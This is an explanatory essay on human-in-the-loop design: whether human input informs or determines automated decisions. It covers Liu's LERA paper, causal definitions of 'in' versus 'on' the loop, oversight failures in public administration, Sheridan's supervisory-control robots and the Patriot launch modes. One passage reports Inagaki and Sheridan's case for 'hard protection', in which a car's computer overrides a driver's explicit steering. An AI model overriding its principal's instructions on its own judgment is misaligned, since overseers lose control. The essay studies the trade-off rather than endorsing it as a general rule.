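# Human-in-the-loop designs: does human input inform automated decisions or determine them?

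## What it means for human input to inform or to determine an automated decision

A human-in-the-loop system is, loosely, an automated system in which a person takes some part while it runs. Engineers, lawyers and software companies use the term for arrangements as different as a pilot in a flight simulator, an officer who authorises a weapon to fire, a caseworker who checks a computer's decision on a benefit claim, and a programmer who clicks "allow" before a coding tool deletes a file. The term is usually reassuring because it suggests that someone could have stopped a bad decision. How far that reassurance is justified depends on whether the system treats the person's input as one more piece of information or cannot act without it.

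An app that pays household bills shows the difference. In one version, the app prepares the electricity payment, messages the account holder, and pays only if she presses "approve". In the other, the message has a "cancel" button, and the app pays at six in the evening unless she has pressed it. If she is on a plane with her phone off all day, the first version leaves the bill unpaid and the second pays it.

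The approve button is a gate, a point the system cannot pass until a human acts. The cancel button gives the customer a veto, the power to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. The bill usually gets paid in both versions, and the bank statement would not show which one she had.

The app could also have a settings page where she can write that she would like to keep £500 in the account. It would weigh that preference against the due date and the late fee, and pay anyway if it calculated that paying was better. Her note is informative input, which means the system may use it but can act without it or against it. Pressing "approve" is determinative input because it settles whether the system acts. The cancel button falls between the two, since the app can pay without any input from her but can't pay if she cancels.

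Four questions sort these arrangements, and they work equally well on a robot or a missile battery:

1. What happens if the human says nothing?
2. What happens if the human says no?
3. Would a different answer have changed the result?
4. Did the human have the time, information and authority to judge?

With a gate, the system acts only if a person approves. With a veto, it acts unless the person refuses, so silence lets the action go ahead. With advice, it can act even after a refusal. Asking whether a different answer would have changed the outcome identifies controls that have no effect, such as a "cancel" button that stays on the screen after the money has been sent. The person also needs time, information and authority, because even a well-designed gate gives them little control if the approval request omits the payment amount or if forty requests arrive every day.

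Computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate, gives a precise way to test whether a different human answer could have changed the outcome. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a machine consults partway through a calculation. The calculation's possible paths form a tree, and the consultation is a "real query" only if the tree forks at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The query is not real if the machine ignores the answer or takes a different path to the same output. They also mention a worse possibility, a machine that inverts the answers people give it.

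However, they don't count a bare halt as an output. They call it "trivial monitoring" when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, whereas a planner that offers several routes gives the driver a real query. This rule is sensible for studying how much of a calculation the human contributes, and they grant that stopping the machine is a crucial safety role. But it is the wrong rule when the issue is whether an action happens at all, such as whether money leaves someone's account, because a halt then has to count as a different result.

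### Liu's argument

In *LERA*, a short paper from January 2026, independent researcher Jing Liu holds that human judgment is "informative rather than determinative" in most human-in-the-loop designs. The paper sets out an architecture for automated systems, also called LERA.

Liu begins by distinguishing judgment from optimisation and execution. Optimisation looks for a better outcome under goals that somebody has already fixed, and execution turns a decision into operations. Judgment, in her sense, settles the prior question of whether the system should be in a position to act at all. In the bill-paying app, working out the cheapest day to pay is optimisation, sending the money is execution, and deciding whether to pay a bill that the customer disputes is judgment.

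Liu then finds that designers of automated systems usually make explicit places for goals, optimisation, generating decisions, carrying them out and feedback, but not for judgment. People add judgment from outside, as a review step or an emergency override, and the system can act whether or not anyone has judged anything.

From this she concludes that judgment governs an action only if it meets two conditions. It must come before execution, because judgment that arrives midway can only influence how the action proceeds. The system must also be unable to proceed without it, which rules out any step that can be skipped, even if the system's designers have labelled it "approval".

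Liu tests three familiar arrangements against these conditions, and all three fail. She applies the phrase about informing and determining to most human-in-the-loop implementations, in which, she writes, execution remains feasible when no human judgment arrives. Approval workflows depend on people following a procedure, and under urgency or heavy volume they may skip the approval, weaken it or record it afterwards. Emergency stops work only once the action has begun and the risk has appeared. She concludes that modern systems are "default-execute", meaning that they act unless something interrupts them. She proposes making them "default-block" instead, so that they cannot act until judgment permits it, much as no current flows until someone closes a circuit breaker.

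The two conditions are useful, and so is the point about approvals. A rule that a manager must sign does not by itself prevent a machine from running without the signature. Many organisations have only the rule but describe it as though the machine enforced it.

Liu gives little support for her claim about "most implementations" of human-in-the-loop designs. She surveys no systems, and the sentence that makes the claim cites only one of the nine works in her reference list, a 1992 book by the engineer Thomas Sheridan on telerobotics, the remote supervision of robots. She gives no page number. A book published 34 years before her paper cannot show how most systems work in 2026, whatever it establishes about the robots of its time. A few lines later, Liu goes further than "most" and writes that "in all cases" judgment remains optional, procedural or reactive.

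Liu's reasoning also has a gap. Liu moves from the premise that a system can execute without human judgment to the conclusion that human judgment merely informs it. The cancel button is a counterexample. The app pays if the account holder does nothing, so it can execute without her judgment. Yet if she cancels in time, no payment goes out, whatever the app has calculated. Liu's conclusion needs a further premise about what the system does when a person refuses.

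Liu could fairly reply that if a system doesn't wait for a person to respond, that person's control depends on having enough time to intervene. How much this matters varies with the case. Someone with six hours to cancel a payment has far more opportunity to act than someone with six seconds, and someone who stops a crane while the load is still in the air has prevented the accident, even though the lowering had begun. Liu's objection is strongest where the harm is complete at the first instant and nobody can undo it. A restatement of her position on a company website, Winston Battery's *LERA Architecture*, limits the proposal to high-consequence and irreversible settings of roughly that kind.

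### A definition by causes

The phrase "in the loop" describes where a person is in a decision process but indicates little about how much they influence the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing it with a causal question about what would have happened without that person.

Baum and Laux define the two roles in terms of a decision process P and a human H. H is in the loop of P if and only if no run of P can effectively produce a decision without H's contribution. H is on the loop of P if and only if every default run of P produces a decision, but in some possible run H steps in and prevents, modifies or overrides that decision, or P itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux call the human in the loop "constitutive" and the human on the loop "corrective", or a gate and a switch for short. Older scales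 of automation, including one that Sheridan co-wrote, put an approval requirement and a timed veto on neighbouring steps, as if the veto were just slightly more automated, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them.

A mandatory sign-off is therefore always a gate, however routine it has become. An account holder who approves every bill without reading it is still in the loop, because no money moves without her approval. The causal definition and Liu's two conditions lead to the same conclusion here. If staff can skip the signature on a busy day, the process can succeed without the human, so the signature was never a gate. If the software enforces the signature, the sign-off comes before execution and can't be bypassed, which meets both of Liu's conditions. So her criticism of approval workflows applies only to those that don't enforce the sign-off.

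The definitions also explain the veto. A person who watches and lets a decision pass makes no causal difference to it, though she might have stopped a bad one. When she intervenes, she becomes necessary for the outcome. The account holder made a difference to the payment she cancelled but not to the two hundred she let through. Whether a person can have this effect depends on timing. Someone who reads the logs every Friday can change how the system behaves next week, and someone who sets a spending limit in advance shapes what it may do, but neither settles an individual decision as it happens. The length of the delay doesn't matter in itself. If the system holds a batch of decisions until a reviewer has looked at them, the reviewer can still act before they take effect, even if that takes days.

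Whether a person is in the loop or on it also depends on which process is being described. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and has no real-time role in emergency braking, although she may have set its sensitivity beforehand. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how the law treats such arrangements, use the example of a lift. No human has been in the loop for moving the cabin to a requested floor since lifts stopped having operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the deciding.

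This matters in practice because it lets a company define the loop around whichever step involves a human. The account holder must approve each payment the bill-paying app displays. If the app also selects which bills to display, she does not approve that selection and never gets to judge the bills it leaves out.

### A place in the process and the capacity to judge

Baum and Laux do not count every causal position in a decision as "human oversight". They reserve the term for a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of interfaces for supervising AI systems, adopts the taxonomy and holds that a gate people pass as a matter of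 routine supplies no oversight. Such a step is still a gate by the questions about silence and refusal, but it fails on the capacity to judge.

There have been some clear failures of that sort in public administration. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes several. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person would get. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser's override was final on paper, but advisers in those offices were seldom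 in a position to use it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, failed in a slightly different way. According to the EDPS, the staff who were supposed to validate the notices could in theory override them and understood enough to do so. But management's targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review. Authority in the fourth question therefore has to include being able to use it without being penalized. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists things an auditor could check: whether the job description explicitly includes the power to override the system, whether each shift has a maximum workload, whether an operator can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and whether anyone periodically tests how operators decide when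 the system's output is hidden from them.

Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached their judgment without the machine from people who rely on it to form that judgment. An example of the second group is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has absorbed the system's way of identifying which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system, but doing so well requires some view of the patient that did not come from it. Long use erodes that view, and giving the clinician more time or authority would not restore it.

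### What people mean by the label

The strict sense of "human-in-the-loop" also appears outside Baum and Laux's work. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) say that in such a system no action happens without a human's approval. They add that this suits discrete choices with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, where the person has time to evaluate the machine's recommendation. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that write software, uses nearly the same definition, but requires a human to approve only *consequential* actions before they run. A person or a piece of software must therefore sort the consequential actions from the rest, which run without approval.

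Legal writers often mean much less by "human in the loop." Crootof and colleagues define it as any individual involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They expressly include people whom others would place "on the loop," and they don't require the person to be effective. They chose this definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think, though they call it misleading in the same article. By this standard, all three versions of the bill-paying app might have a human in the loop, since the customer has some part in whether the bill gets paid in each version.

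The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different roles, partly for historical reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields whose uses of the phrase have now merged. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied data from which the system could learn, for instance by labelling the images it classified with the least confidence. These roles differ greatly in what they let a person decide. Someone who labels images influences every later output of the system but does not decide any particular one.

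Liu's claim needs a careful reading. On the strict definition, a system that can execute without human judgment is not a human-in-the-loop system with respect to that execution, so the share of human-in-the-loop systems that can execute without the human is zero by definition. If a system needs a human to make the decision but can carry it out independently, the human is in the loop only for the decision. Liu's claim, which concerns execution, is then still about a process without a human in its loop.

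Liu plainly did not mean to contradict herself. The strict definition does not refute her either, since Baum and Laux propose it as a way to use the words and deliberately do not survey existing usage. On a charitable reading, she is claiming that most systems people sell, regulate or defend as "human-in-the-loop" can in fact act without the human. That is an empirical claim, and it might well be true. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the phrase implies safety in deployed decision systems where it should not, and they compare it to polluters' "greenwashing". But Liu's claim needs evidence of how particular labelled systems behave, and neither a definition nor a citation can replace that evidence.

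### Who decides and who advises

So far, the human has informed or determined the decision and the machine has acted. In many workplaces these roles are reversed, with the machine providing advice and the human acting.

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of system that exchange information with a human expert. In "human-in-the-loop" systems, the AI is in charge of the decision. For example, a video service recommends clips, and a person corrects it when it shows something inappropriate. The system takes the correction into account but still decides what to show. In "AI-in-the-loop" systems, the human is in charge. For example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and an AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may keep the prescription because the pain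 is acute, or realise that the patient never mentioned the condition and change it.

This usage makes Liu's claim nearly true. If a human-in-the-loop system is one where the AI controls the decision and human input guides it, then human input in such systems is informative more or less by definition. The same claim is false on Baum and Laux's terms, and this difference comes entirely from the definitions.

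This is only nearly true because a person can hold a gate without being in charge. For example, Natarajan and colleagues would automate fraud detection, with the AI flagging suspicious transactions and humans confirming them. If the bank freezes no account until someone confirms, that person is a gate inside a system that the AI otherwise runs. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, borrow the distinction and describe human-in-the-loop systems as ones where AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. Yet the human roles they list range from approving or rejecting an agent's proposed action to monitoring without intervening.

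A human who formally makes the decision, like the physician, may in practice just pass on the system's recommendation. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision, but according to the EDPS, they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS considers a decision to be automated in effect when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it.

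How often people agree with a machine does not by itself show whether they are accepting its advice without thinking. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure could come from officers who had stopped thinking, or from officers who checked every case and found the system usually right. Telling them apart requires cases where the advice was wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, and experienced radiologists were susceptible as well as novices.

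## Sheridan's remotely supervised robots

Liu's only source for her claim about human-in-the-loop systems is a 1992 book by Thomas Sheridan, who was a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When he published it, his group had been experimenting with remotely supervised robots for about thirty years. The group described one of its machines, an arm that could take a nut off a bolt, in enough detail for a reader to follow each command.

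### Working through a signal delay

Around 1945, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory made a pair of linked arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved one arm from outside a sealed cell, and the other copied its movements inside. Motors and closed-circuit television later replaced the mechanical linkage, so the operator could be any distance away. Over very long distances, however, the signal was delayed. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on research for space robots, that laboratory experiments had shown by 1965 that such delays made remote arms and vehicles hard to control. The Surveyor lander showed the same problem on the Moon.

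A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and as long to come back, so an operator on Earth who moves a robot arm there sees the result more than two and a half seconds later. If she keeps moving the arm before then, she is working from an old picture and the arm overshoots. The safe method, which engineers call "move and wait", is to make a small move, stop, wait for the updated picture, and correct. A job of forty small moves would include more than a minute and a half of waiting. Letting the operator feel the forces on the arm makes things worse, because continuous force feedback that reaches her hand late makes the system unstable.

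In 1967, Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell proposed putting a computer beside the arm. Controlling an arm means repeatedly measuring where the hand is and what it is pressing against, comparing that with the aim, and adjusting the motors. If the operator makes the comparison, each repetition has to wait for signals to travel to Earth and back. A computer on the spot can finish each repetition in a fraction of a second, so the delay affects only the operator's instructions and the reports sent back. The operator can then tell the hand to grip a rock instead of closing its fingers a millimetre at a time. According to Sheridan, the 1967 work also showed an advantage when there was no delay, because a hand that is about to drop something must react faster than a distant person can.

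Sheridan calls this arrangement supervisory control. A human gives instructions from time to time, and a computer runs the control loop in between. In *Superman*, a 1979 report on an experimental arm for undersea work, Brooks and Sheridan base the idea on a supervisor's relationship with a subordinate. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the subordinate how to do it, monitors and corrects the results, and trusts the subordinate with the details.

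In his chapter on space robots, Sheridan treats "telerobotics" as nearly a synonym for supervisory control. He says the human sends the machine goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, and "suggestions and orders". The machine reports its progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data if the human asks for it.

That list contains both kinds of human input. A suggestion informs the decision, since the machine may do something else, while an order determines it if the machine obeys. Knowing that a robot is under supervisory control is therefore not enough to tell which kind of input its operator has. One has to look at what a particular machine did with a particular instruction.

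### An arm that removes a nut

In 1966, the US military was trying to recover a hydrogen bomb from a steep undersea slope off Palomares, Spain. The crewed submersible *Alvin* got caught in the bomb's parachute while marking the spot, and an uncrewed vehicle then attached the lines and raised the bomb. Brooks and Sheridan open their report with this story because it showed that a remote machine could do delicate work where people were in danger. But divers worked about four times as fast as the manipulators of the day, so Brooks, then a master's student of Sheridan's, built a system to see whether a computer could make the manipulators faster.

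The system, SUPERMAN, connected a pair of Argonne arms to a minicomputer. The operator used a control arm or a joystick to move a working arm in view of television cameras. The computer was always in one of six states. In STANDBY, the operator moved the working arm by hand control or picked a program to run. In DEFINE, she recorded a new program by moving the arm into position and pressing buttons, and in EDIT she changed it. EXECUTE ran the program, STOP froze it, and TAKEOVER returned control of the arm from the computer to the operator.

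The program for removing a nut worked roughly like this:

1. The operator places the hand on the nut and starts the program. She has marked it as "relative", so the computer works out every later position from wherever the hand is now, and the same program fits any nut.
2. The hand grips with a force that she has set and turns through 180 degrees.
3. The arm pulls outward a short distance, and the computer reads the force resisting the pull.
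4. If the force is above 100 units, the nut is still on the bolt. The arm moves back in, lets go, returns to its first position and repeats the cycle.
5. If the force is below 100 units, the nut is free and the program ends.

A second program dropped the nut into a box, and the operator could store the two together under a single button.

While the program runs, the computer tests the force to determine whether the nut has come off and branches accordingly, without further human input. But the operator chose the test and set the threshold at 100, and those choices determine how the arm behaves on every nut afterwards. If she had set the threshold far too low, the arm would have kept turning a nut that was already loose.

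Once the operator had pressed EXECUTE, she could "only interrupt the computer" or change its goal. She changed the goal by pressing a numbered button that sent the program to a different labelled point. She could interrupt the computer with the STOP button, which halted all movement until she told the computer to continue, branch elsewhere or return to STANDBY, or with a red panic button, which cut the power to the arm. She could also pull on the control arm or joystick, and the computer would yield.

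Returning control to the operator was difficult because SUPERMAN's control arm commanded a position. An airline pilot who disengages an autopilot commands a rate of turn, so she can start from whatever the aircraft is doing. But SUPERMAN's working arm might have moved during a program while the control arm stayed locked, and it would have jumped if it had copied the control arm at the moment of takeover. Brooks and Sheridan therefore had the computer keep the initial mismatch and shrink it gradually while the operator worked. The operator could press STOP to speed this up, but could not leave the TAKEOVER state until the mismatch was gone. They ran separate experiments to find a rate of correction that would not confuse someone in an emergency.

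The arm stayed out of computer control until the operator pressed EXECUTE, so the button was a gate. After that, the program kept running if the operator did nothing, with two exceptions. In "step" mode, which operators used for testing, the computer carried out one command per button press, so every command had its own gate. If the arm hit something, the computer sounded an alarm, backed the arm away to relieve the pressure, and waited for a person to press a button before trying again.

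The human operator could stop the arm at any point while the program ran, and if she had, the nut would have stayed on the bolt. She had this veto only when the system was configured normally. A switch on the computer's front panel had the option "Disregard Takeover Commands", so the machine's setup determined whether a pull on the stick counted as a command.

The operator was also well placed to judge. She had two video monitors, meters showing the force on each joint, and a screen where a pointer followed the program as the arm carried it out. She also had no delay in the laboratory. On the Moon she would have been watching events 1.3 seconds old, and her order to stop would have taken another 1.3 seconds to arrive. Delay is the reason for supervisory control, but it also weakens the supervisor's veto. A distant arm that has struck a rock needs to stop by itself. Brooks and Sheridan recognised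 the same problem for undersea vehicles, which can lose contact with the surface, and wrote that such a vehicle should be able to continue, stop or return on its own. Before contact is lost, someone has to choose which of the three it will do.

### What Brooks and Sheridan measured

In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan tested whether an operator did better with the computer than without it. They compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. The simplest was a set of switches that moved each joint at a fixed rate. The others were a joystick, a control arm whose position the working arm copied, and the same control arm with force feedback, which let the operator feel what the working arm touched.

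The experimenters used six tasks: fetching a tool from a rack, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting thirteen small objects into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and digging with a shovel. Three people did each of the first four tasks and one person did each of the last two, giving fourteen pairings of person and task. With four manual modes, one or two camera views, manual or supervisory control, and five repetitions, the full design came to 1,120 runs. They cut this to 680 because the computer always took the same time on some parts of the work, so those parts didn't need repeated measurement.

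Supervisory control was faster than the switches, the joystick and the control arm without force feedback, but slightly slower than the control arm with force feedback. Operators made fewer errors under supervisory control in every comparison. The gains were largest for fetching and returning the tool, where the operator only had to press a button, and smaller where she first had to line the hand up with a nut or a valve. Untrained operators gained more than trained ones.

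Brooks and Sheridan thought that the computer could in principle match the best human movements, since it could replay them. In practice, it lost time calculating coordinates and paths and checking its sensors, and it followed fairly rigid routes while people adapted theirs as they went. They also noted, only as an observation after the fact, that people asked for rests between manual runs because they were tired and bored, but did the supervised runs back to back without complaint.

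These results come from very few people, and the most experienced was Brooks himself, with more than 200 hours of practice on such arms. The experiments also took place under ideal conditions, with no delay and a clear signal. Brooks and Sheridan expected supervisory control to have a larger advantage with a delay, which is plausible because an operator using move and wait must wait out the delay after each move, but they had not yet tested this. They also did not measure how well people noticed a program going wrong and stopped it.

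In the sorting task, operators occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the object to the wrong bucket. The computer did not assess where each object belonged, so the operator's input determined the result even when it was wrong.

### Ten levels and four stages

SUPERMAN's operator could hold a gate or a veto depending on which mode she had chosen, and engineers wanted a way to describe such differences. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers might share the work of running undersea robots, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the form in which people now usually cite it. In paraphrase, with the consequence of silence added, it runs:

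| Level | What the computer does | If the human says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Action when the time runs out |
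| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Action |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Action |

At level 5, as with the approve button in the bill-paying app, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, as with the cancel button, it acts unless a person stops it, so someone who is asleep or out of the room has in effect agreed. Yet the two levels are one step apart on the scale, just like levels 2 and 3, where the only change is that the computer offers a shorter menu. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the change in kind between levels 5 and 6 as "just another increment".

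The scale has a second break between levels 6 and 7. At level 6, the human can prevent the action by refusing in time. From level 7 onward, she learns of the action only afterwards, if at all, and the scale gives her no chance to refuse. It therefore makes sense to divide the scale between 6 and 7 when asking whether the human can stop an action, and between 5 and 6 when asking whether the machine waits for her approval.

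The descriptions of the levels state plainly who acts and when. People lose that information when they use only a level's number and treat automation as a single scale from low to high. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone had expected.

A single number also describes a machine like SUPERMAN poorly. The operator chose the task, which sounds like level 1, while the computer ran the arm and returned control at the end, which sounds like level 7. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. During nut removal, the computer acquired the force reading, analysed it to tell whether the nut was free, and moved the arm, but the operator decided whether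 to remove that nut. A human can therefore fully determine a decision, rather than only advise on it, even when the action that follows is highly automated.

### When the machine should overrule the driver

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) examine the principle, common in aviation, that "the human must have final authority over the automation", and argue that whether it is correct depends on the context. People get distracted, misread situations and run out of time. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a computer that detects that a driver is late in braking should do nothing because nobody has told it to act.

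They compare two designs for a car that is following another. When the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind has not reacted, the computer sounds a warning in one design and applies the brakes in the other. In both designs, the computer must first recognise that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is taking no action.

Write U for an unsafe situation and NA for a driver who takes no action, and put quotation marks around what the computer concludes. Then P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer reports an unsafe situation when there is one, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it reports an inactive driver when the driver is inactive. With a warning there is a third factor, P(IA|warning), the probability that the driver then initiates an action that deals with the danger. If the computer's two judgments fail independently of each other, the probability of preventing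 the accident is:

- with a warning, P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)
- with automatic braking, P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises danger 95 per cent of the time and an inactive driver 98 per cent of the time, and that 70 per cent of drivers respond properly to a warning. The warning then prevents the accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.65, and automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

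Braking can never do worse than warning in this model, because the only difference is a factor that cannot exceed one. This assumes that the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them. The size of the difference depends on how often drivers respond properly to warnings. If 95 per cent of them did, the first figure would rise to about 0.88 and the case for taking the decision away from them would be much weaker.

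The computer can also do harm when it is wrong. If the road is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, a false alarm occurs with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), where S means the situation is safe. The formula is the same for both designs, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver and may lead her to ignore the next one, while a false emergency stop could get her hit from behind.

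Inagaki and Sheridan give these probabilities separately for safe and unsafe situations, so comparing the designs still requires an assumption about how common danger is. Suppose there are 10,000 moments when the driver is not braking, ten of them dangerous, and the computer mistakes a safe road for a dangerous one once in a thousand times. With the earlier values, automatic braking prevents about nine of the ten accidents and warnings prevent six or seven. Each design also produces about ten false alarms, which under automatic braking become needless emergency stops. Whether preventing two or three more accidents justifies those stops depends on the traffic behind, which the first pair of formulas does not include.

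A designer could reduce false alarms by letting the computer collect evidence for longer before it acts. Automatic braking allows at least a short delay, but a warning doesn't, because the delay would leave the driver less time to respond.

In their second example, the computer must instead stop the driver from doing something. She is about to change lanes while a faster car is coming up from behind in the next lane. Besides sounding a warning, the computer could use "soft protection", which stiffens the steering wheel but lets her push through, or "hard protection", which ignores her steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most accidents because, as before, the result doesn't depend on whether she gives way. It also does the most harm when the computer has misread the road, because it blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection only makes her push harder.

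The computer's task is also harder here. A braking system can read the brake pedal directly, but a lane-change system has to infer what the driver intends, for instance from how often she glances at the side mirror, and it must do so early enough to be useful.

Inagaki and two colleagues had earlier tested automatic braking and hard protection in a driving simulator in which the computer made no errors. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but didn't fully accept hard protection, though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest soft protection as a compromise, since the machine can take authority and the human can take it back.

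These designs are unusual when judged by the questions used for the other cases. The driver's failure to respond triggers automatic braking. With hard protection, the driver has given a clear instruction, and the computer uses it as evidence of her intention and then acts against it. While the protection lasts, her steering informs the computer's decision but does not determine it. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that a rule requiring drivers to be in control at all times, such as the one in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, would forbid a machine to act this way, but they think safety sometimes requires it.

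### Whether Sheridan's work supports Liu

Liu cites Sheridan's *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), which its publisher describes as a synthesis of three decades of MIT research on machines that let people work in hazardous places and control complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. She gives no page reference for the 415-page book, so readers can't tell which passage she had in mind. But her sentence makes two claims, and the work Sheridan published before and after the book is relevant to both.

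Liu writes that in most human-in-the-loop implementations, execution remains feasible without human judgment. Supervisory control fits this description between instructions, because it is designed to let the arm keep working while the operator waits for a picture. SUPERMAN, however, did not begin a program until a person pressed a button. In Liu's terms, it was default-block at the start of a program and default-execute from then until the end.

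She could object that pressing the button authorised the removal of a nut but not each movement involved, such as the fourth half-turn with a hose caught in the fingers. The objection is fair and shows again that the answer depends on which process is in question. The operator was a gate for the program as a whole but had only a veto over each half-turn, unless she chose step mode, which made her a gate for each command too. The same arm, computer and operator could stand in either relation, so citing this type of machine can't establish which relation is the usual one.

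Liu's second claim, that the human's judgment is "informative rather than determinative", doesn't describe SUPERMAN. The operator's choice of task, her force threshold and her order to stop all determined what the arm did. Sheridan's mention of suggestions leaves room for advice, but he also mentions orders.

Liu also cites the 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues to support her criticism of approval workflows, and this citation has a similar weakness. Level 5 of the scale doesn't specify whether a lock or a staff rule makes the computer wait for approval, so it can't show that most workplaces have only the rule.

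The closest thing to Liu's description in Sheridan's own work is hard protection, where a machine receives a human's instruction and overrides it. Inagaki and Sheridan defend hard protection, but they propose it for particular emergencies and contrast it with the ordinary case, in which the driver decides. Liu wants machines that can't act until a human has judged. An automatic brake built on that principle would wait for the driver who had failed to notice the danger. Liu accepts delay to keep humans in charge of irreversible actions, but here the delay would itself cause the irreversible harm.

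Another problem is that Liu uses a book about robots to support a claim that also covers finance and other automated decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues argue that the loop in Sheridan's work is real and that decision systems have nothing like it. They point to an early drawing by Sheridan and his colleagues in which signals run from a robot's sensors to a controller and instructions run back to its actuators. A human who joins this loop sees the effect of each instruction. A system that decides on a benefit claim takes in information from many sources, but its decision does not normally go back to those sources. Wilson and colleagues allow one exception for systems that keep learning from human corrections, but add that these learning loops aren't designed for oversight.

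They think the phrase "in the loop" misleads because it has two meanings. Someone kept in the loop by a colleague receives information and isn't expected to act, whereas a control loop produces action by default. A company can therefore say that a person is "in the loop", which suggests that the person has some control over the system, when the person only receives reports.

This is a persuasive objection to borrowing evidence from robots, though it applies less to the power grids, vehicles and industrial plants that Liu also has in mind, which do have sensors and actuators. It doesn't settle whether human input in a decision system is binding. A benefits office whose software cannot issue a decision until a caseworker signs has no loop in Sheridan's sense, but the signature still determines whether the decision goes out. The caseworker can't intervene partway through, as SUPERMAN's operator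 could by stopping the arm between half-turns of a nut, because a letter refusing a claim goes out all at once.

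## The Patriot missile system and the limited time to veto

The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a switch that determines whether the crew must approve each launch or can only veto launches the system has already decided on. The crew, radar and targets are the same in both modes, so comparing them shows what difference the switch makes when a decision takes a minute and nobody can undo it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Investigators then examined what the crews had seen and done.

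### From radar to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. The radar detects and tracks an object. The computer classifies the track by comparing features such as its speed, altitude and angle of descent with criteria that engineers programmed in advance. It also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft should automatically reply. The result appears as a symbol on the crew's display. The crew adds information from other sources and applies the rules of engagement, the orders that state when it may fire.

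John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. These are levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

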